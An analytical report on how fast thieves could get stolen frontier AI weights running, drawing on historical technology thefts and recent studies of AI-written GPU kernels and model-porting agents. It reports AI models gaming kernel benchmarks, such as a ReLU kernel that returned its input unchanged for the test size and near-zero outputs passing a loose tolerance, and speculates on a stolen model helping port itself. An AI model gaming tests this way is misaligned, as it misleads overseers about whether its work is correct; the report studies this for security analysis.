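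Tupolev's engineers had to reproduce about 105,000 parts using Soviet materials. American aluminium sheet came in fractions of an inch, such as 1/16 (1.5875 millimetres), but Soviet mills made metric sizes. For each part, the engineers had to choose a slightly thicker or thinner sheet and check that the part was strong enough without being too heavy. The finished bomber weighed less than 1% more than the original. The engineers used a Soviet engine from a bureau that had started by building American engines under licence in the 1930s, so they had a good deal of absorptive capacity.

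By 1951 Soviet-built jet fighters were shooting down B-29s over Korea, and the Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, was outdated. But it had given the Soviet Union a way to deliver an atomic bomb over long distances. Soviet factories had also learned to make many new materials and instruments, and Tupolev's next important bomber, the jet-powered Tu-16, flew in 1952.

The Soviet computer programme did less well. In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. At the end of 1967 the Soviet government decided to build compatible machines, mainly so it could use the large amount of software already written for IBM's. The first Soviet models appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the successor, System/370.

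The difference between copying software and copying hardware is unusually clear in this case. The Soviet bloc could copy IBM's programs exactly from tape, though engineers still had to adapt them. The machines took about four years because Soviet industry had to make its own circuits, disk drives and printers, which were often less reliable than IBM's. Copying IBM gave Soviet users far more software than they would have had otherwise, but it committed the country to following IBM several years behind. Some Soviet designers later blamed the policy for leaving their own computers short of money.

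Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriched uranium in centrifuges. Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and a list of Urenco's suppliers, and was soon running Pakistan's own enrichment project. Pakistan first enriched a small amount of uranium in 1978, but did not produce enough highly enriched uranium for weapons until the 1980s, because that required thousands of centrifuges to work together reliably.

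Khan's network later sold similar designs and parts to other countries, which allows a rough comparison between buyers with different skills. Pakistan took a little over two years to enrich uranium. It had Khan himself, who had seen the machines in use, and engineers who treated the project as a national emergency. Iran began buying in 1987 and announced in 2006 that it had enriched uranium to the level used in power reactors. Libya bought complete centrifuges and many parts from 1997, but gave up its programme in 2003 without having enriched any uranium. Iran and Libya were also under more outside pressure and may have tried less hard, so knowledge doesn't explain all of the difference.

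### Twenty years of East German espionage

These cases are famous, so they may not be typical. The records of the Stasi, East Germany's ministry for state security, offer economists a better sample. The Stasi ran a large network of informants in West German companies, and Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, estimate how much this network helped the East German economy between 1970 and 1989.

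An earlier version, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, explains the method in detail. A surviving Stasi database lists 189,725 pieces of information, each with a date, a source and keywords. The economists used the keywords to assign the items to 16 sectors of industry. For each sector they also calculated total factor productivity in both countries, which is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. They then estimated

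$$\Delta g = \beta s + \text{other factors}$$

where $g$ is the natural logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity, $\Delta g$ is its change over three years, and $s$ is the number of items that arrived over the previous three years per million euros of the sector's output. Their main estimate of $\beta$ was −0.049, which means that the gap narrowed more in sectors that received more stolen information. Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary of the research, gives 1.4 items per million euros as the typical variation in $s$ (one standard deviation). Multiplying the two gives a reduction of 6.9 percentage points in the log gap.

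A link like this doesn't prove that spying caused the improvement, because the Stasi might have sent more informants into sectors that were about to improve anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore looked at what happened after productive informants suddenly stopped reporting, often because they had retired or lost their jobs. The flow of information to those sectors fell for reasons that probably had little to do with East German plans. The effect estimated this way was more than twice as large as the main estimate, although the difference could be due to chance. They also tested whether the stolen information seemed to help 18 other Western countries that never received it. It didn't, apart from one weak result that went the other way.

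The published version estimates that, without the espionage, East German productivity would have been 13.3% lower relative to West Germany's by the end of the Cold War. In the 2017 data, West German productivity in 1989 was 2.89 times East Germany's. If East Germany's relative productivity had been 13.3% lower, the ratio would have been

$$\frac{2.89}{1 - 0.133} \approx 3.33$$

Two decades of spying on a huge scale reduced the West German advantage from about 3.3 times to 2.9 times. That is a substantial benefit for the cost of a spy network, but most of the gap remained.

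Most of the benefit came from a few items. The Stasi graded much of its information from 1980 onwards and rated only 2.8% of the graded items "very valuable". In the 2017 estimates, a "very valuable" item had roughly 70 times the effect of the average item. Items with low grades also seemed to help more than average ones, so the grades were an imperfect guide. The weights of a frontier model would surely have received the top grade.

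Stolen information also helped most where East Germany was already close behind. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by the size of the existing productivity gap. The effect was about 12 times as large in the group with the smallest gap as in the group with the largest, where it could not be distinguished from zero. They attribute this to absorptive capacity, the ability to make use of outside knowledge. A Chinese laboratory a few months behind the frontier is much better placed to use stolen technology than most of East German industry was.

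Spying reduced East Germany's own research, at least as measured by patents. In sectors that received more stolen information, East German inventors applied for fewer patents afterwards. Glitz and Meyersson simulated the economy without espionage, and the estimated benefit of espionage fell by about a quarter when they included the extra patents East Germany would have produced. In an interview quoted by OODA Loop, Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" but not a way to become a world leader.

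The sector that the Stasi targeted most, electronics and computers, fits that description. West German productivity in this sector was 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. In the 2017 simulation, the gap without espionage is 6.6 times. The historian Kristie Macrakis counts East Germany's copy of the IBM 360 as an early success, but says that espionage reached its limits in the late 1970s and 1980s, when the country tried to make advanced memory chips. She also argues that the secrecy surrounding stolen material conflicted with the openness that good research needs. A laboratory that hid a stolen model from most of its staff would have the same problem.

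East German researchers did learn from stolen technology, however. *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (Hünermund and Hipp, 2024) traced more than 25,000 East German inventors after 1990, when nearly all their former employers closed or reorganised. Inventors in fields where espionage had given them access to Western knowledge were more likely to keep inventing in reunified Germany. They had spent years analysing and imitating Western products, and new employers apparently found that experience useful.

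East Germany was a planned economy under a trade embargo, and its spies mostly copied documents by hand. Glitz and Meyersson accept that these differences may limit what their results imply for today, but they think countries with strong central governments may turn stolen information into productivity in much the same way.

### Stolen software that worked at once

American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company, supplied electronics and control software for wind turbines made by Sinovel, then the largest turbine maker in China. In March 2011 Sinovel stopped accepting its deliveries. That month, an engineer at American Superconductor's Austrian subsidiary copied the source code and sent it to Sinovel, which had secretly recruited him. By June, American Superconductor's staff had found an unauthorised version of the software running on a turbine in China.

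Sinovel could move so quickly because it already had the turbines and electronics that the software was written for, and it had hired someone who knew the code well enough to adapt it. American Superconductor lost more than $1 billion in market value and cut over half its jobs. A US jury convicted Sinovel of stealing trade secrets in 2018. The theft saved Sinovel a large bill but didn't make it a lasting leader in wind power. Its sales collapsed within a few years for other reasons, and it left the Shanghai stock exchange in 2020.

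EternalBlue needed even less work. The US National Security Agency had developed the program to break into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017. Attackers used it 28 days later to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

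The attackers did not have to find the flaw or write the most difficult part of the program, and the parts they did write were much worse. A security researcher stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. The attackers also could not reliably tell which victims had paid, and they collected little more than $100,000. A criminal group that ran a stolen model with its own hastily written scaffold could easily end up with a similarly uneven system.

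| Case | What the copier had | What was missing | Time to a working copy | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-4 bomber | Three complete aircraft | American materials, tools and documents | About two years from Stalin's order; four until large numbers were in service | A bomber that soon became outdated, and a stronger aircraft industry |
| Soviet System/360 clones | Software, manuals and some machines | IBM's factories and engineers | About four years | Plenty of software, but a permanent lag behind IBM |
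| Pakistan's centrifuges | Designs, supplier lists and Khan's experience | A centrifuge industry | A little over two years; several more for useful quantities | Nuclear weapons, and designs for sale to others |
| East German espionage | 189,725 items on many technologies | Varied by sector | Varied | A smaller productivity gap and fewer patents |
| Sinovel's turbine software | Source code, compatible turbines and an insider | Very little | About three months at most | A large saving, but no lasting lead |
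| EternalBlue | A finished program | Nothing essential | 28 days until WannaCry | Worldwide damage, and little income for the attackers |

The top and bottom of the table differ strikingly, but the sample is small. Also, the software cases became public because the stolen programs worked. If a thief never got a stolen program to run, the victim might never find out about the theft.

### Copying the weights exactly

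Stolen weights resemble EternalBlue more than the B-29 in one important way: they can be copied perfectly without a factory. The thief doesn't have to repeat the training that produced the weights, just as the WannaCry attackers didn't have to find the flaw in Windows. The closest parallel to Tupolev's problem with sheet metal is having to convert the weights to a number format that the thief's chips support, and Huawei has done this kind of conversion with little loss of accuracy.

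But EternalBlue was ready to use, and it attacked ordinary computers that were already running everywhere. Weights without model code are more like IBM's software would have been to Soviet engineers who had never seen an IBM manual. The thieves would have a perfect copy of the data but would still have to build the machine that interprets it. Most of that machine is software, so building it should take much less time than the four years Soviet industry took to build its computers.

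The software cases are therefore the best guide to getting a stolen model running for the first time when the thief has the whole stack, or at least the model code and tokenizer. Sinovel's three months is probably too long an estimate for such a thief, since outsiders have often run leaked AI models within days. If the thief has only the weights and the architecture is unfamiliar, the failed laser copies are a better guide. Those lasers didn't work because of one detail the builders hadn't thought of, even though they had every part they knew about.

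### The skill of running a model well

A stolen model, like machinery, takes skill to run well. Much of that skill is tacit, and a laboratory acquires it by running its own models.

But an AI engineer can practise much faster than a laser builder could. Collins reports that a more advanced TEA laser might take several weeks to build, even for someone who had built one before. If finding a mistake took 80 attempts, they would take about three years at two weeks each, while a computer could run them in an hour and twenty minutes at one minute each. Writing the code for each attempt and loading a very large model would take longer than that, but the AI engineer would still be much faster. Trial and error can often replace tacit knowledge if the trials are quick and the engineer can tell when one has succeeded.

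That last condition is much harder to meet for parity than for first run. It is obvious whether a laser works, but a port can run with errors that go unnoticed. Tupolev's engineers could compare any part of their bomber with the B-29 they had kept whole, and the people who copied IBM's computers could check whether IBM's programs ran on them. The thief of an unreleased model has a perfect copy of the weights but nothing comparable to check the port against, and in this respect is worse off than Tupolev was.

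Pakistan's centrifuges and the Soviet computers are the closest precedents for the problem of running a stolen model at scale. Pakistan could enrich a little uranium years before it could produce useful amounts. Similarly, a thief could have one copy of a model working well and still lack the chips and tuned software to run 200,000. The delay should be shorter for AI because a laboratory can transfer chips from its other work, whereas Pakistan had to buy or build every centrifuge. But the Soviet computer industry never caught up with IBM in manufacturing, and China's shortage of advanced chips could also outlast several generations of stolen models.

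These delays matter more when the original becomes outdated quickly. The B-29 was still worth copying three years after it landed in the Soviet Union. If the American lead in AI is about six months, as Dean estimates, a three-month delay that Tupolev would have considered trivial could deprive an AI laboratory of half the benefit.

### Building the next model

Stolen weights are also of little help in building a successor, because they don't include the training data, the training code, or a record of failed experiments. East Germany's experience suggests that a country can use stolen results for years and still fall further behind in a fast-moving field. A laboratory that assigned its best engineers to port stolen models might likewise neglect its own research.

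The Soviet aircraft industry did better than that after the Tu-4, probably because it had to make every part itself. Its factories had to learn new methods to copy the bomber, and they could use those methods in later aircraft. But an engineer can copy stolen weights without knowing how to train such a model, much as Sinovel could run the turbine software without being able to write it. Porting the model does teach the thief something about its architecture, and that knowledge would carry over to a new model.

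The analogy fails most clearly here, because a stolen model, unlike a stolen bomber, can help to design its successor. It can suggest experiments, write training code and produce examples for training another model, which would make up for some of what the weights leave out. It would also have learned much from the developer's training data that the thief's own models had not. The older thefts do not show how much this help would be worth. That depends on whether the port is good enough for research and whether the thief has enough chips to train a new model as well as run the stolen one.

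## Does the barrier shrink as AI software becomes standard and AI writes more of it?

AI laboratories in the United States and China share many standards, unlike the American and Soviet mills whose differing standards for aluminium sheet caused trouble for Tupolev's engineers. The laboratories publish weights in the same file formats, describe models in the same library and often serve them with the same engines, so a thief's engineers may already know most of the software that a stolen model needs. AI agents can write some of the rest. But the leading developers also use their own chips and say less about their models than they used to, so the software the thief's engineers know may not suit the model.

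### One definition, many engines

Shared formats such as safetensors and GGUF let any engineer open a weight file, but the model code has to come from elsewhere, such as Hugging Face's Transformers library. The company's *Transformers v5* (2025) reports that the library has more than 400 architectures, up from 40 five years earlier, and adds one to three new models every week.

Inference engines used to need their own version of each model's code. One engine, vLLM, can now directly run a model definition written for Hugging Face's Transformers library and add its own batching and memory management. The slides *transformers write once run everywhere* advertise this as "No Porting Required". According to the library's documentation, *Transformers*, the same definition also works with most training programs.

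This gives a thief ten times as many known designs to try as in 2020, each with working code. It also lets an engineer who has worked out a stolen model's design write it down once, then get a reasonably efficient server and the software for further training with little extra work. That server would still be slower than an engine with kernels made for the model, and Hugging Face leaves writing those kernels to the engines' developers.

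Hugging Face is also building a tool that identifies which known architecture a new model resembles. It compares code with code, so it could help a thief who had part of the developer's software but not one who had only the weights.

### What the leading open models share

Nearly all large open models share the same basic structure, and most of the largest use mixtures of experts. They differ much more in how they use information from earlier text.

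| Model | How it looks back at earlier text | Other unusual parts |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Half the layers see only the last 128 tokens | A capped activation function |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | An extra component scores earlier tokens, and the model attends only to the relevant ones | Compressed keys and values |
| Qwen3.5-2B, March 2026 | Some layers use ordinary attention, and others keep a running summary | None that matters here |
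| Gemma 4 E2B, April 2026 | Some layers see a short window, and some share stored keys and values | Per-layer embeddings |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Layers merge every 4 or every 128 tokens of stored context into one entry | Several running totals, which the layers mix |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, 2026 | A scoring component like DeepSeek's, with pooled keys | Experts in blocks of 8-bit numbers |

Developers have a strong reason to keep changing this part because agents work with very long contexts. NVIDIA reports that DeepSeek-V4's design needs 90% less memory for stored context and 73% less arithmetic per token than DeepSeek-V3.2. An engineer who knew only the 2025 models could not have guessed how V4's layers work from the shapes of their weights.

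New parts spread quickly once somebody publishes them, though. GLM, made by a different company, uses both DeepSeek's compressed keys and values and DeepSeek's method for choosing relevant tokens. So the open models are converging on a shared set of parts more than on a single design. A stolen model is therefore easier to port if its developer used parts from that set.

### Support on the day of release

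Whether an engine can run a new model straight away is a fair measure of how standard the software has become. *EngineAgent* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists when four engines for phones and other small devices first supported three new models.

| Engine | Qwen3.5-2B | Gemma 4 E2B | MiniCPM-V 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | Same day | Same day | Same day |
| MNN | Same day | 7 days | Not supported |
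| MLC-LLM | 6 days | Not supported | Not supported |
| ExecuTorch | 30 days, text only | Not supported | Not supported |

That is four of the 12 combinations on release day and seven in all. Even same-day support can be limited or faulty. llama.cpp at first ran all three models only on ordinary processors, and its developers kept fixing its version of Gemma 4 for days afterwards.

Software support is better for large models on data-centre chips, at least when the models are well known. Shan and colleagues report that vLLM and SGLang both ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia chips from its release, and that Huawei had its own working version. On the same day, AMD's chips could barely run the model, and Nvidia's own engine, TensorRT-LLM, couldn't run it correctly.

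Supporting a model on release day takes preparation. Adding Qwen3.5-2B to MNN changed more than 4,200 lines in 42 files, which is too much code to write and test in an afternoon, so the engineers must have had the design in advance. MNN's record illustrates this because Alibaba develops both MNN and Qwen. MNN immediately supported Alibaba's model on three kinds of processor, took a week to support Google's on one kind, and never added the third company's model.

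A thief gets no such help, so the slower entries in the table are a better guide, though an imperfect one. ExecuTorch's developers probably spent part of their 30 days on other work, so a laboratory that assigned its best engineers would probably need less time. But those developers could copy from Qwen's published code. If the thief had only the weights, someone would have to recover the design before starting the work that took ExecuTorch 30 days.

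### DeepSeek's production code

DeepSeek has gone further than other developers in publishing the software behind its service. With V4 it released a kernel that runs a whole mixture-of-experts step at once. The kernel divides the experts into groups, so the chips can compute one group while sending tokens to or from another. DeepSeek says this could in theory be up to 1.92 times as fast as a simple version.

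On 20 October 2026, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the engine that runs its large-scale services on Nvidia and Huawei chips. It also released a component that prepares the model's input and reads its output in the same way as DeepSeek's service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). Many of the faults that made tool calls fail in other companies' copies of Kimi K2 were in this kind of software.

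In early December DeepSeek also published the code it uses in production on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, including its kernels and the code for communication between chips, memory management and scheduling. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from two hours of live service with V4.1 Flash. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens, the median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token of the answer, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

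Those figures depend partly on software that DeepSeek hasn't fully released. *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), reports that 97.2% of the input tokens were already in a cache, a store of earlier calculations that many machines share, so the chips had to process only about 2,750 new tokens per request. Without a cache, they would have had to process 36 times as many. DeepSeek has not yet fully released the shared cache or the software that separates prompt reading from generation and spreads requests across copies of the model.

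For a Chinese laboratory with a stolen model, this release still removes a lot of work. Its engineers can see how a leading developer schedules jobs and moves data on the same chips they would use, and the licence lets anyone reuse the code. In the same article, Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese institute CCID, says outside teams no longer have to work these things out from scratch. How much the laboratory could reuse unchanged depends on the stolen model, because the scheduling code works for almost any design but the attention kernels are written for DeepSeek's attention mechanism.

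### What closed developers do differently

All of this evidence comes from models whose developers wanted outsiders to run them. The companies with the most valuable unreleased models publish much less, and claims about how far their software has diverged from standard software mix facts with guesses.

| Possible difference | What outsiders know |
|---|---|
| Chips | Google and Amazon design their own, and Anthropic serves Claude on both companies' chips as well as Nvidia's |
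| Data-centre software | Court documents show that Google has its own software for joining thousands of its chips, but the details are confidential |
| Architecture | The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra runs layers more than once, which OpenAI has not confirmed |
| Secret operations | Nobody outside the developers can say whether any frontier model uses one |

Software tends to drift from the public version when one organisation maintains its own copy. *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (Chen, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes this among chip makers, whose private versions of public engines differ in how they load models, choose kernels and send data between chips. A model that runs in the public version may therefore fail in the chip maker's. A company that writes its whole engine for its own data centres has even less reason to stay compatible.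 DeepSeek's release is consistent with this, since the parts it has held back are mostly those that coordinate many machines.

Open models could also be a poor sample of unreleased ones because developers who want people to adopt their models have a reason to avoid unusual parts. Each unusual part delays support in somebody's engine. A developer that runs its model only on its own servers doesn't have that problem, so it can use any operation that its own engineers can make fast and choose sizes that suit its own chips.

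There are limits to how far this goes. DeepSeek V4 is an open model with very unusual attention, so the wish for compatibility evidently doesn't stop a developer from making large changes when they save enough memory. Researchers also move between companies and take ideas with them. And most parts of the open models that closed developers have released, such as gpt-oss and Gemma 3n, have been recognisable, though OpenAI and Google may have kept their best ideas out of them.

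A stolen model would most likely have a familiar overall architecture, an attention method that is new in some details, and kernels written for chips the thief may not have. The thief could use public software for most of it. The rest might be a small share of the code but still take most of the engineering time.

### Kernels written by AI

Until recently, only a small number of specialists wrote custom kernels. In each of KernelBench's 250 tasks, an AI model has to replace ordinary PyTorch code with a faster kernel. According to a summary in *AutoSci* (2026), the best models of early 2025 matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks.

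*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, September 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 56 of the simplest tasks. The model wrote correct kernels for 51 of them. On 22, its kernel was faster than the best standard alternative, typically by about a quarter.

They then asked how much such kernels would speed up a whole model. If operation $i$ takes a share $s_i$ of the running time and a new kernel makes it $\sigma_i$ times as fast, the time saved is

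$$\sum_i s_i\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

of the total. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answers questions on an Nvidia chip, 86% of the time goes to matrix multiplication and attention, for which there are already excellent kernels. Only 8.9% goes to operations that GPT-5.6 might plausibly improve. Even infinitely fast kernels for those operations would save no more than 8.9%, and the realistic saving is about 1.3%.

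A thief could gain far more than that, because this model had a standard design and ran on the best-supported chips. When AMD's engineers made DeepSeek V4 Pro a hundred times faster, they cut the time per token by 99%. By the same formula, the slow general-purpose code and the limits it put on batching must have accounted for at least 99% of the original time. A stolen model with a new attention mechanism, running on chips that nobody has written suitable kernels for, would start in a similar state.

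Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, ran a test closer to this situation. They took 30 operations, in 440 sizes, from the systems that serve Alibaba's models. Six AI agents had to write kernels for a chip not made by Nvidia, in a programming language they had hardly seen in training. The kernels from the best two agents, which used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, gave correct results in about 92% and 91% of cases.

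Speed was the weak point. Weighted by how much time each operation takes in Alibaba's service, GPT-5.5's kernels reached only 10.7% of the hardware's theoretical maximum. But on the typical operation, GPT-5.5's kernel took only 18% longer than the one Alibaba uses, so Alibaba's own kernels must often be far below that maximum too. The agents fell much further behind on heavy operations such as attention. The hardest operation was a compressed mixture-of-experts step, where only 22% of attempts were correct. A thief with a large modern model would need that kind of kernel.

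Yang and colleagues then built a specialised agent that measures each kernel, revises it and consults a library of several hundred expert examples. Its kernels beat the ones Alibaba's engineers had tuned by hand for both attention operations. Much of the gap evidently came from a lack of written know-how, which a laboratory can collect. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the success rates are probably out of date.

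### Wrong kernels that passed the tests

Some impressive speeds came from kernels that skipped the computation they were supposed to do. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports one that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an activation function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The kernel checked whether the input was the size used in the standard test and, if so, returned it unchanged. Because the test used only positive numbers, this passed as correct and was scored as 374 times faster than PyTorch.

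Zhang and colleagues added tests with negative, larger and very small numbers, and compared the kernels with PyTorch in a faster mode that most engineers would use. The average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times. Most of the drop came from the fairer comparison, but the extra tests also caught incorrect kernels.

Agarwal and colleagues also had wrong kernels pass their test. In one task the right answers were all around 0.0000025, but the test accepted any error up to 0.01, so a kernel that returned all zeros would pass. One kernel filled in only 0.3% of its output and scored as 283 times faster. They investigated only because that speed was physically impossible. A second wrong kernel scored a believable 1.7 times faster, and for two days they thought it was their best result.

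Ordinary mistakes can be just as hard to notice. In Alibaba's test, about one in nine of the kernels that compiled returned the right type and quantity of numbers but with the wrong values. People make such errors too. TensorRT-LLM's week of corrupted output from DeepSeek V4 Pro began after a safety check correctly stopped a kernel from running on matrices of a size it didn't support. Shan and colleagues found that Nvidia's engineers removed the check instead of extending the kernel, so the kernel produced wrong output without raising an error.

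A careful thief can catch most faulty kernels if a slow but correct version of the model already runs. Engineers can feed real text through both that version and the one using the new kernels, then compare the output of every layer. The test needs varied inputs and strict limits on how far the outputs may differ. The engineers have no such reference for checking the slow version itself.

### Agents that port whole models

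Writing kernels is one part of adding a model to an engine. The port also requires changes to the code that reads the model's settings, converts its weights, connects its operations and manages its memory. Huang and colleagues built EngineAgent, a group of AI agents, to do all of this for phones. One agent writes the code, a second diagnoses failures and a third looks for faults in the result. Before a new model arrives, the agents study the engine and practise building and testing it with models that already work.

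The researchers set 12 tasks, one for each combination of the three models in the release-day table and four engine-chip pairs. Where support already existed, they gave the agents an older copy of the engine and forbade them to look up the real solution. A port counted as a success only if it ran on an actual phone and its scores for the next token matched those of the original model.

| System | AI model | Successes | Average time | Average cost per task |
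|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 of 12 | 4.9 hours | $2.11 |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1 of 12 | 4.8 hours | $2.28 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 12 | 4.8 hours | $14.90 |
| EngineAgent | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9 of 12 | 3.8 hours | $1.53 |
| EngineAgent | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 12 | 4.2 hours | $11.29 |

Nine successes in only twelve tasks are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 43% to 95%. But four hours and a few dollars are very little compared with the days or weeks it took to add a model to some of these engines. The preparation mattered more than the AI model. EngineAgent succeeded three times without the agents' map of the engine, and five times without the practised tests. With both, a cheap open model did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. A thief could therefore do this kind of work on its own servers, without sending any of the stolen model's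 code to an American company.

Some of the failures came from poor checking. In an earlier trial, Codex stopped after an incomplete build and never tried the model on the phone.

Chen and colleagues tested larger models on data-centre chips. Their system, MetaInfer, finds a working way to perform each operation before trying to make the model faster. It moved DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash to the Nvidia A800, an older chip that can't calculate in FP8. An existing port of the DeepSeek model had run out of memory because it converted whole arrays to a larger format before using them. MetaInfer's agent rewrote that step to convert small pieces as they were needed. It reused the general lessons for GLM but still had to write new code for GLM's attention and expert layers, which differ from DeepSeek's.

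The third port moved DeepSeek V4 Flash to the K100AI, a chip from the Chinese company Hygon. The first working version produced about nine tokens per second with a context of 128,000 tokens. Tuning raised this to 23, but the chip still took 140 seconds to process the prompt. DeepSeek's live service starts answering in about a quarter of a second, but it uses newer chips and has nearly all of the prompt cached. On the A800, tuning made generation 6.7% faster on average but made prompt processing slightly slower in most of the tests. The three ports are case studies without a measured success rate, and Chen and colleagues don't report how long they took or how much they cost.

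Chip makers are packaging their knowledge for such agents. *AIPC* (2026) lists tools from AMD, Huawei and Intel. Huawei's tools cover converting models, serving them and writing Ascend kernels. *From PyTorch to the NPU* (2026) describes agents that convert models for four companies' runtime software, though its results are preliminary. Some of the tacit knowledge that slowed earlier thieves is being written down, so an agent can increasingly read from a file what an engineer once had to learn from a colleague who knew the chip.

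All of these systems started with more than a thief might have. EngineAgent compared its ports with the original model's output. MetaInfer generated test cases from working code, including the correct choice of experts and the numbers passed between layers. If the thief has the developer's model code, agents can do the same, and the results above apply fairly directly. If the thief has only the weights, agents can still write a program for each guess about the architecture, which would have been slow by hand, and score it by how well it predicts ordinary text. They would need close supervision, because a port that mistakenly let the model use the next token when predicting it would score very well on that test, and an agent rewarded for the score might well find that mistake before the right design.

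### Could a stolen model improve its own port?

AI 2027 assumes that Agent-2 helps its thieves get it running efficiently. That help depends on whether the model can do useful work on the first version of the port, which may be extremely slow.

A stolen model running on a simple port could probably write faster software for itself. GPT-5.5 wrote about 1.19 million tokens to produce kernels for all 30 of Alibaba's operations. At 100 tokens per second, a model on a simple port would take 3.3 hours to write that many. At two tokens per second, the highest speed reached on AMD's chips the day V4 came out, one copy would take seven days, and several copies could share the work. Cost is no obstacle either, since a porting task that costs $11.29 in total on an efficient service would cost about $960 on a port that was 85 times as expensive to run.

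The gains could then build on each other. If each round of tuning doubled the port's speed and the first took seven days, the second would take three and a half. Seven rounds would make the port 128 times as fast in just under 14 days.

That is optimistic, because compiling and testing take the same time however quickly the model writes. Models also don't reliably improve code they have already written. When Agarwal and colleagues asked for faster versions of 11 working kernels, two rounds produced no overall gain, and one kernel that ran 67 times slower than PyTorch came back unchanged. The specialised agents did improve their kernels over many rounds, but they had measurements and expert examples to guide them.

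The thief can also port the stolen model using models that anyone can download, so the stolen model speeds up its own port only to the extent that it is better at the work than those models. At porting small models, DeepSeek V4 Flash already does as well as GPT-5.6 Sol when both have good tools. The stolen model's advantage should be larger on hard kernels and on faults nobody has seen before.

The stolen model would help least with silent errors in its own port. A model that uses its experts slightly too little is a slightly worse programmer, but it can still contribute because tests will catch much of its bad code. It can't determine by introspection how capable it was before the theft. It could suggest experiments and inspect the code, as a good engineer could, but it would have no better reference than the engineer to compare the results with.

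### Which stage changes most

Convergence on standard designs and software helps a thief most in getting a stolen model to run for the first time. If the model is built from published parts, the thief's engineers are choosing among designs that already have working code, and shared inference engines then take them a good part of the way to running it at scale. Divergence makes both stages harder. A secret operation can delay the first run for a thief who has only the weights. For a thief who has the code, the main work is writing new kernels to run the model at scale.

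Automation helps most with running the model at scale, because speed is easy to measure, a slow but working version provides correct outputs to check against, and an agent can try hundreds of changes. Automation also helps the thief get the model running for the first time sooner, especially if they have some of the developer's code.

Automation may also make developers' model designs differ more. Developers have avoided some unusual designs because their engineers would have to write all the supporting software. If agents can write it in days, a developer can use a more unusual model and several versions for different chips. The thief's agents would then have to catch up with software that the developer's agents kept changing, without the developer's documentation.

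Parity changes least. Published code such as DeepSeek's shows how a careful developer formats conversations and reads tool calls, which should prevent some mistakes, and agents can run far more tests than people can. But neither shows the thief how well an unreleased model is supposed to perform. If a port's three stages took four weeks each, in sequence, and agents made first run and scale ten times faster, the total would fall from 12 weeks to just under five. Four of those weeks would be spent on parity, finding hidden faults.
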